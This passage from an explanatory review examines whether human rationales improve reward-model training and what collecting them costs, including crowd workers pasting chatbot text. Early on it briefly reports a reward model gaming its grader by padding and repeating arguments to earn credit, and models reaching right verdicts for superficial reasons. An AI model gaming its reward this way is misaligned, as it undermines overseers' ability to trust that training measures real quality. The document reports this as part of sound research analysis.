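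Suppose six of the eight verdicts are right, but only two of those six come with sound reasons. With label-only training, the average reward is 0.75, and training reinforces all six equally. A 1-point bonus for sound reasons raises the average to 1. The two right verdicts with sound reasons are then 1 point above average, the four with unsound reasons are average, so training doesn't reinforce them, and the two wrong verdicts are 1 point below average.

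When the researchers rewarded the model only for covering the annotator's arguments, it exploited this by listing as many arguments as possible. They then penalised unmatched arguments, but after long training the model began repeating the same arguments, so they told the grader to check for repetition.

A small test suggests that annotators' rationales help the grader. The researchers judged whether the reasons in 49 comparisons were correct. GPT-5 mini agreed with them on 42 when it checked the reasons against an annotator's, and on 24 when it judged them without an annotator's rationale. For the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 45 and 36. The researchers could also see the annotators' rationales, and if they used them, the test favoured checking against the annotators' reasons. The rationales helped the stronger grader less, and they may help newer models even less.

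### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

One of the paper's examples compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model correctly picks the first answer, but its rationale is that the first is better structured and that both are factually correct. The annotator preferred the first answer because the second contains historical mistakes. Training on labels alone would give the model full reward because its choice matches the annotator's.

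Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how often this happens on HelpSteer3. When the verdict was right, the reasons failed the matching test 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on labels. Right answers with faulty reasoning were rare on maths problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

These percentages probably overstate how often the reasons were bad. The match score is:

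match score = 2 × shared arguments / (model's arguments + annotator's arguments)

If an annotator gives one argument and the model gives the same one plus two more, the score is 2 / (3 + 1), or 0.5, which narrowly fails the test even if all three arguments are valid. People can also give different valid reasons for the same label, as they often did in the natural language inference datasets.

A second annotator's rationale might therefore fail the same test fairly often. Several people judged each HelpSteer3 pair, so researchers could measure how often by comparing their rationales. Without that figure, it is hard to say how much of the 26% to 44% is due to poor reasoning.

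The basis for a reward model's scores matters even when it ranks responses correctly. A model that scores egg recipe B higher because it is longer will be right if B is also more useful. But a chatbot trained to maximize that model's scores will learn to write longer answers, whether or not they are useful.

### How much the answer key improved accuracy

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the main RM-NLHF experiment came with human critiques. For the rest, a second model learned to predict what score the reasons would have received, and it kept training as the reward model changed. Wang and colleagues found this step necessary after an earlier experiment, in which scoring reasons on half of the pairs and using only labels on the other half worked worse than using only labels on all of them.

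A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on labels averaged 61.6% accuracy on seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for RM-NLHF, but the seven scores behind that figure average 63.4%, so the gain is just under 2 points, not 3.2. Accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, including those unrelated to HelpSteer3.

The corrected average also weakens the evidence from one of the paper's ablations. In that ablation, the model that predicts scores for reasons also trained on pairs without human critiques, using a crude target based only on whether the verdict was right. Average accuracy was 63.3%, so using the crude targets lowered accuracy very little.

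The researchers then trained one chatbot with each reward model, and four AI judges compared the chatbots' answers. On average, the chatbot trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons, the one trained with the label-only reward model won 39%, and the rest were ties. The RM-NLHF chatbot gave shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain its higher win rate.

Li and colleagues found almost no benefit when they ran RM-NLHF themselves. The table compares it and two newer methods with label-only reinforcement learning.

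| Method | Who wrote the reference reasons | Base model | Labels only | With scored reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF, original experiment | Annotators | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| RM-NLHF, run by Li and colleagues | Annotators | Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% |
| RM-NLHF, run by Li and colleagues | Annotators | Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | Annotators | Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 69.2% |
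| EnGRICH | Annotators | Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| RIGHTDIFF | A language model | Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 81.1% |

Each figure is an average over several benchmarks, which differ between papers, so only figures in the same row are directly comparable. Li and colleagues used less data than the original RM-NLHF experiment and different base models, and they had more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's. Still, their result means the original gain of 2 points may not be typical.

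### Turning rationales into checklists

Li and colleagues' own method, EnGRICH, gets more information from each rationale than a single match score provides. They used 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned each critique into a checklist of points that a good comparison should mention. A smaller model then learned to write these checklists from the prompt and the two responses alone, so it could write them for the other 48,000 pairs.

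For the egg recipes, a checklist might contain "Response B covers large eggs from the fridge" and "Response A gives a cooking time". A separate checker marks each point as covered correctly, missing or stated wrongly. The score is:

score = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + 2 × wrong)

With three points correct, one missing and one wrong, the score is 6 / 9, or 0.67. As in RM-NLHF, a comparison earns this extra credit only if its verdict is right.

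EnGRICH also uses the checklist when all eight verdicts on a pair are wrong. With labels alone, such a pair provides no training signal, because every comparison gets the same score. EnGRICH returns one of the failed comparisons to the model with the marked checklist, but without the right verdict, and asks for a revision. If the revised verdict is right, the revision replaces the failed comparison in training.

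EnGRICH raised average accuracy by about 3 points over label-only training on both base models. Excluding the HelpSteer3 benchmark, which resembles the pairs with human critiques, the average gains were 3.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.0 for Gemma3-12B.

Chatbots trained with the resulting reward model also did better. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the chatbot scored 84.8% before training, 87.1% after training with EnGRICH, 84.1% with RM-NLHF, and 83.7% with the label-only reward model.

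Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method, using Gemma3-12B. The averages below come from their results on the seven benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% |
| No revision of failed comparisons | 69.3% |
| No extra credit for reasons | 68.2% |
| Reasons scored only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.4% |
| Checklist writer stops learning after the human critiques | 66.7% |
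| Label-only training | 67.4% |

The method did slightly worse than label-only training when the checklist writer learned from the human critiques and then stopped. It did no better than label-only training when the checklist writer kept learning but the reward model's reasons were scored only on pairs with human critiques. The gain therefore depended on using the checklists on other pairs and continuing to adjust them. On those pairs, the checklist writer's only feedback was whether its checklists gave higher scores to comparisons with the right verdict.

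The human critiques may still have helped. Li and colleagues also varied the number of critiques from 0 to 12,000 while keeping the same 60,000 labels, and report that more critiques consistently improved accuracy. But each added critique also came with a checklist from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the ones being trained. To separate the two contributions, the researchers would have to let Qwen3.7-Max write the same number of checklists without seeing any human critiques.

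### The same idea with machine-written reasons

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to running the experiment without human rationales. Its reward model first lists the differences between two responses and marks each one as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both responses on each criterion, and gives its verdict.

A large language model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the reward model's training examples. Chen and colleagues kept an example only if its verdict matched the existing label and its quotations appeared in the responses. They call the reference reasons "human-verified", but the checks they describe are automatic.

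During reinforcement learning, the reward for a comparison is the share of the reference reasons that it matches, or zero if its verdict is wrong. Each claim can match only one reference reason, and claims beyond the number of reference reasons don't count. Without that limit, the model listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

Both the label-only version and the full method started from a model that had already learned to imitate the machine-written examples.

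| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdicts with unsupported reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Imitation, then labels only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Imitation, then labels and reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognise the better response when its length and formatting change. Training on labels alone raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, which suggests that the model had started to rely on superficial features. Scoring the reasons raised accuracy on both benchmarks.

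The last column is weaker evidence because a reason counts as supported if it matches reference reasons of the kind the model had learned to produce. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on HelpSteer3 pairs whose annotators agreed, but Qwen3.7-Max prepared the reference reasons there too. The figures show that the reward model's reasons became more like a larger model's, but not necessarily more like those of the people who chose the labels.

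RIGHTDIFF's instructions also treat length and formatting as immaterial reasons for a preference unless the prompt asks for them. If an annotator prefers the short egg recipe because it is short, that reason would be immaterial. A developer may want this rule, but it overrides a common source of disagreement in preference data regardless of the annotators' views.

### Human content, extra text or training method

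The label-only models also wrote comparisons before their verdicts, and Li and colleagues report that comparisons were of similar length across the methods they tested, so extra text doesn't explain the gains from reinforcement learning. In the experiment with conversation ratings, by contrast, random words produced part of the improvement.

The training method clearly matters, since imitating human critiques made Qwen3-4B less accurate, while EnGRICH used critiques from the same source and made it more accurate. Scoring reasons also helps when all eight verdicts are right. Label-only training then gives every comparison the same score, which leaves the model nothing to learn from, but scoring the reasons still separates well-reasoned verdicts from those that were right by luck.

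Any reasonable way of scoring reasons could provide this benefit, whether or not a person wrote the answer key. RIGHTDIFF gained 2.5 points with machine-written reasons, similar to EnGRICH's gain with human critiques. The two methods differ too much to show that the sources are equally good, but a gain of this size doesn't seem to require human reasons.

The main evidence that human content adds something is the 49-comparison test and EnGRICH's improvement with more critiques. Neither shows how much of the benefit would remain if a strong language model wrote the rationales instead. The main experiments also lack a control that gives each pair the human rationale from a different pair. If accuracy still rose with these shuffled rationales, their content couldn't be the cause.

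Human rationales seem to change what reward models write. On HelpSteer3, the RM-NLHF model used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while the label-only model used 1,633. The RM-NLHF model also used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "clear" and "comprehensive" less often. A requester who wants people to read the reward model's reasons may value these changes even if accuracy barely changes.

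The reinforcement learning comparisons also used small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba also trained a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-NLHF, which averaged 73.0% on their benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 74.6% without any training for the task. Human rationales may help small models learn distinctions that larger ones already make. If so, the gain would shrink as the base model improves.

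### Whether the trained models are more consistent

A more accurate reward model can still change its preference when the two responses swap places. The older Bradley-Terry model can't, because it scores each response separately, which also prevents circular preferences. A generative reward model that takes both responses together as input can have both problems, so a developer who switches to one in order to use rationales loses both guarantees.

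Response order affects how generative models learn. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, possibly because the second response more often came from a stronger model. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA therefore showed their generative model each pair in both orders during training. This raised overall accuracy from 86.8% to 88.1%, and accuracy on hard chat from 76.1% to 82.2%. They don't report how often the model's verdict still changed with the order.

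The main results for the newer methods don't include that figure either. RM-Bench comes closest to measuring consistency, since each item compares each of three versions of the better response with each of three versions of the worse one. But researchers report the average accuracy over these comparisons, not how often all nine verdicts agree.

Li and colleagues did test every pair in both orders on LitBench, a benchmark of creative writing, but they report only the average accuracy. For EnGRICH with Gemma3-12B, it was 69.6%. If the verdict changes with the order on a share d of pairs, the model is right exactly once on each of those pairs, so:

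average accuracy = share right in both orders + d / 2

An average of 69.6% is therefore compatible with any d from 0 to 61%, so the model may give the same verdict in both orders on every pair or on as few as 39% of them. Li and colleagues already have both verdicts for each of the 2,480 LitBench pairs, so they could calculate d by counting how many match.

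## What rationales cost and what noise they bring

A developer who wants rationales has to pay annotators for the extra time it takes to give them. In published measurements, labeling with a rationale took anywhere from 7% longer to about six times as long, mostly because researchers asked for different kinds of reasons about different items. Some rationales are also empty or misleading, and crowd workers now often paste in text from a language model.

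### How much longer a label takes

Zaidan and colleagues timed four people, two of the researchers and two paid students, as they labelled film reviews. Each person labelled 50 reviews without highlighting and 50 others with highlighting. Adjusted for review length, labelling with highlights took the four people 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long as labelling without them. Each person highlighted between 5 and 11 phrases per review on average, so each phrase added only about 5 to 13 seconds. Zaidan and colleagues call this almost a worst case, because annotators marked so many phrases to support a single two-way choice.

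The student whose time rose most had been the fastest at plain labelling, at 28 seconds per review, but took longer than the other student once both had to highlight. This student may have spent some of the extra time on reading they had previously skipped, and a requester might be glad to pay for that reading.

Workers in the relevance experiment copied a single passage, and Kutlu and colleagues report that experienced workers averaged 29 seconds per page with an excerpt and 27 without. These workers earned more per hour if they chose the first adequate passage, while Zaidan's annotators were told to provide convincing support. Reading also takes up most of the time workers spend on a web page. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), reading averaged more than 20 seconds per page, longer than the judgment itself.

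The experienced workers were 8% of the total but did about half the work. The other 92% judged four or five pages each on average, so most probably stopped before they became quick. Kutlu and colleagues found that judging times fell more slowly with excerpts than without, which suggests that excerpts added more than two seconds to these newcomers' times.

Timings for pairs of AI responses vary even more. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared long responses to difficult questions. They took an average of 419 seconds to choose the better response, and 455 seconds (9% longer) when they also highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each one and briefly explained their choice.

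The figure of 36 seconds looks too low, since annotators marked about ten passages and ticked about 40 boxes per pair. Highlighting may have saved them some re-reading, or the plain comparisons may have been slow for another reason, such as harder pairs or less practice.

At the other extreme, He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, asked trained annotators to explain their choices aloud afterwards while watching a screen replay of their work. The choices took about 57 seconds each, and the spoken reasons took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes.

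| Items | What annotators provided | Time compared with a plain label |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 to 11 highlighted phrases | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Web pages, experienced workers | One copied passage | 1.07 times |
| Pairs of long AI responses | Highlights, tick-boxes and a brief explanation | 1.09 times |
| Pairs of AI responses | Spoken reasons over a replay | About 6 times |

None of these studies separately measures the time added by the most common request, a few typed sentences about a pair of responses. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a text comparison took 79 seconds on average, including ratings and an optional written reason. Every group had the option to write a reason, so the study can't show how much time this added.

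Typing speed gives a rough estimate of how much time a rationale adds. The rationales in HelpSteer2-Preference average about 80 words, which takes two minutes to type at 40 words a minute. Two minutes would roughly triple the time for one of He and colleagues' 57-second choices but add only 29% to one of CH-Wang and colleagues' comparisons. The relative increase therefore depends heavily on how long annotators need to read the responses.

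### Rationales or more labels

In the relevance experiment, asking for excerpts gave more accurate results than paying for extra plain labels. A majority vote of three labels with excerpts came close to 90% accuracy, while five plain labels reached 84% with a simple vote and 86% with the Dawid-Skene method. At the experienced workers' speeds, the three labels with excerpts take 87 seconds per page (3 × 29) and the five plain labels take 135 (5 × 27), a saving of 48 seconds.

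If excerpts had doubled the time per label, as they did for most of Zaidan's annotators, three labels would have taken 3 × 54 = 162 seconds. The break-even point comes from dividing the two numbers of labels:

longest worthwhile time ratio = plain labels needed / labels needed with rationales = 5 / 3, or about 1.67

Collecting excerpts saves time here only if each label with an excerpt takes less than about 45 seconds. Only one of Zaidan's four annotators stayed below a ratio of 1.67.

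Newcomers do half the work, so their speed matters too. If newcomers averaged 60 seconds on a plain label, excerpts would still save time overall as long as newcomers took less than about 116 seconds on a label with an excerpt. If the requester also wants someone to check the excerpts, a checker on the same hourly pay could spend up to 16 seconds on each before the saving disappeared.

The requester's bill depends on pay as well as time. McDonnell and colleagues report paying five cents per label with or without an excerpt, so three labels with excerpts cost 15 cents and five plain ones cost 25. At the ten cents they paid for excerpts in their pilot, three labels would have cost 30 cents, more than the five plain ones. Five cents came to about $6 an hour for experienced workers and less for slower workers, so part of the apparent saving may have come from workers doing extra work for the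 same pay.

The ratio of 1.67 also assumes that three labels with excerpts can replace five without them. That may be true only for an unscreened crowd. If a trained team needed four labels with excerpts to replace five without them, the break-even ratio would be 1.25.

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a requester who collects rationales on a fixed budget has to label fewer pairs. A rationale that adds 9% to the labelling time reduces the number of pairs by about 8%, one that doubles the time halves it, and spoken reasons like those He and colleagues collected would leave about a sixth of the pairs. Whether the remaining pairs are more useful depends on what the requester does with the reasons. In the pathology experiment, for example, extra labelled reports improved the classifier more than highlighted passages did.

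### When disagreement is worth having

The break-even calculation compares the cost of reaching a given accuracy, so it needs a gold label. Without one, the requester can't establish that three labels with rationales are as accurate as five labels alone, even if agreement is higher.

Fewer labels also make it harder to see how opinion divides. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer egg recipe and 40% the shorter one. Three annotators chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), making it look as if there is no disagreement. Five annotators will all agree only 9% of the time. A requester who wants to know how people differ may therefore lose more by dropping two labels than by going without rationales.

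Unlike extra votes, rationales show why the people who did answer chose as they did. CH-Wang and colleagues count variety in these reasons as a gain because it shows more of what people care about. Their annotators' choices agreed with a kappa of 0.47, but the annotators hardly ever marked exactly the same passages for the same reasons. The researchers point out that nobody had to mark every strength and weakness, and that an annotator might well have endorsed the marks that others made. There is no common measure for comparing a rationale with an extra vote, so the requester has to decide which question the dataset should answer.

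### Empty and misleading rationales

Some annotators give no useful rationale. McDonnell and colleagues cite advice from Alonso (2009), who found that when written feedback was compulsory, many workers submitted unhelpful text that software couldn't easily remove, so he made it optional. Excerpts are easier to check than free text, but workers in the relevance experiment still entered "N/A" for some pages they rejected.

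A worker who submits an odd-looking excerpt may still have judged the page carefully. Kutlu and colleagues checked an excerpt of placeholder Latin and found that the page was an unfinished template with no real content. Another worker copied a programming error message, which was a real fault on the page. A filter for strange text would have discarded both labels, although the excerpts were fair evidence that the pages were useless to the searcher.

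"N/A" was a somewhat reasonable answer, since no excerpt can prove a page irrelevant. The researchers considered asking for excerpts only when workers rated a page relevant, but decided against it because workers might then have chosen "not relevant" to save effort. A preference task that requires a reason for choosing A or B but not for a tie would similarly tempt workers to choose a tie.

According to Kutlu and colleagues, Hasanain and colleagues (2020) used a compromise for an Arabic search collection. Their in-house assessors copied an excerpt from each relevant page. For other pages, they picked a reason from a list, such as "no relevant information, but links to a page that might have some", or wrote their own if none fitted. A similar list could let preference annotators report omissions, such as "leaves out a safety warning".

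Readers can't always tell from a highlighted excerpt alone, even a careful one, which label it supports. Two of Zaidan's annotators highlighted some of the same text in support of opposite labels, including a sentence that began, "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". One took it as praise and the other, wrongly, as criticism.

To keep explaining from disturbing the judgment, He and colleagues collected reasons after the choices and used the replay to help people remember. But people often can't report what caused a choice, and a replay of their clicks doesn't show them the cause.

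### Rationales written by language models

An annotator can now ask a chatbot for a fluent reason in seconds. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often people do something similar in surveys. In July and August 2025, they paid 250 people in the United States to answer questions about drones and privacy, some of them in free text. Software recorded typing, copying and pasting. The researchers suspected a participant of using a language model if they:

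- copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere,
- pasted at least once for every free-text question, or
- admitted it when asked at the end.

On Prolific, 4 of 50 people (8%) met one of these conditions. On Mechanical Turk, 41 of 49 (83.7%) did, although all of them had approval ratings above 98%. The researchers couldn't confirm any individual case, and some Mechanical Turk workers may have ticked "yes" to the last question without reading it. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or using several accounts.

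Surveys differ from preference annotation, and Mechanical Turk's problems began before chatbots. But the early evidence for excerpt rationales came from Mechanical Turk. Chatbots remove much of the effort that used to deter careless workers, so requiring a rationale may deter fewer of them today.

Asking people not to use AI may help on a better platform. None of the 50 Prolific participants who received this request met the conditions for suspicion, but the difference between none and four could easily be due to chance.

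Blocking copy and paste had mixed results on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of the 51 people in this group still used a language model. They had to judge this by other signs, so the apparent fall from 83.7% is uncertain. A new problem was that 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. The software also received no typing data from 13.7% of the group, who may have switched off the script that blocked pasting. A requester who wants excerpts as rationales would have to let annotators highlight text, because a block on copying would also stop honest workers.

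Recording what people paste looks more useful than trying to stop them from pasting. Two researchers who read the answers without knowing whom the software had flagged suspected most of the same people, but missed 11 of the 46. Speed didn't reliably identify suspected users. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

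Many researchers nevertheless watch for fast work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed machine-written answers, and 28 of the 44 named unusually quick completion as a sign. Only five had used automatic detectors, which often fail on text that someone has paraphrased. Six had kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them. (Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

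Fewer researchers probably noticed machine-written text than received it. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had noticed it, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for.

Machine-written reasons also distort the checks that requesters run on rationales. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected machine-written answers were longer than the others, with a median of 31 words compared with 12, and covered four themes instead of one. They also resembled each other more, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535 compared with 0.347. A filter that keeps the labels with the most similar rationales, as McDonnell and colleagues' did with excerpts, could therefore favour workers who used chatbots, as could a rule that discards short reasons.

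The labels that come with such reasons may also be worse. Suspected chatbot users answered a simple reading question correctly 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for everyone else, although current chatbots got it right. Xu and Malkin think some people generated the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. An annotator who did this would submit a thoughtful-looking reason for a random preference. But nearly all the suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, so the gap may partly reflect the platform.

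All of these data date from before agents that can complete a web survey by themselves became widely available. Agents based on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people when Xu and Malkin tried them. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend that surveys include instructions addressed to AI systems, which would catch an agent that follows them but not a person determined to hide their use of one.

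### Cheaper ways to ask

A requester doesn't have to collect a written reason for every label. The table is based on the assumptions that writing a reason doubles the time per label and that two annotators judge each pair.

| Design | Time compared with plain labels | What the requester learns | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text on every label | 2 times | A reason for each choice | Use in training reward models; no clean test of its effect on preference labels |
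| Tick-box on every label | Slightly more than 1 | Which listed quality the annotator names | Time, but only together with highlights and a brief explanation |
| Free text on a random 10% | 1.1 times | Common reasons and each annotator's habits | Use in training and prediction, not its effect on consistency |
| Free text only where labels conflict | 1.4 times | Why people differ, but not mistakes they share | Accuracy on images, which did not rise from explanations alone |

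Tick-boxes work only if the list contains the reasons people have. In a pilot, CH-Wang and colleagues had three annotators write short comments on passages in 100 responses, then grouped the comments into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Later annotators ticked reasons from this list, so the requester pays for free text only once. De Langis and colleagues offered five options, one of which was "other". They paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, but had no comparison group without the tick-box, so its cost and its effect on the choices are unknown.

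Marked passages can partly make up for the extra work they require. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, which produced an average of 9.4 extra training pairs per comparison. Human judges preferred the chatbot trained on these rewrites to one trained on plain preferences. The gap in their ratings corresponds to a win rate of about 73%, with a margin of error from 51% to 81%. The researchers wonder whether the ticks were necessary, since the model might have inferred what was wrong from the highlights alone.

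Collecting reasons for only a sample of labels reduces the added time proportionally. Even if giving a spoken reason made a label take six times as long, explaining 10% of labels would add only half to the total time. He and colleagues gave language models between one and eight of an annotator's past choices and had them predict the person's other choices. Adding the spoken reasons improved predictions more than adding records of clicks and reading, and the best version of the method was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a model given no information about the annotator. A few explained choices per person may therefore be enough to learn someone's standards. Classifiers trained on film reviews also gained most of the benefit of explanations when only half the reviews were explained.

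Nobody seems to have tested whether requiring rationales for a sample of pairs also makes annotators label the other pairs more carefully. It might, if annotators couldn't tell before choosing which choices they would have to explain. If the rationale box appeared before they chose, they could concentrate on those pairs and rush the rest.

Asking for reasons only where labels conflict saves less than it seems to. The table's figure assumes that two annotators disagree on 41% of pairs, as in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, and that both then write a reason. They would usually have to reread the pair first, which adds time the table leaves out. A requester who had planned on one label per pair would also have to buy a second label for every pair to find the conflicts, bringing the total to 2.8 times the cost of a single plain label, compared with 2 times for a single label with a reason.

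Another way to save time is to collect several labels from each comparison. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators watched two videos of a robot, named the qualities that mattered to them in their own words, and chose a winner on each quality, which reduced the time per label. For the egg recipes, an annotator might type "works for cold eggs" and "no chatter" and pick B on the first and A on the second. This records a trade-off that a single preference would omit, but the requester still has to find out which quality matters more.

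Recording annotators' behaviour in the background takes none of their time, and Zaidan and colleagues suggested tracking eye movements this way in 2007. A study by He and colleagues recorded clicks, reading order and time spent on each part of the screen, but adding these records often made its predictions worse.
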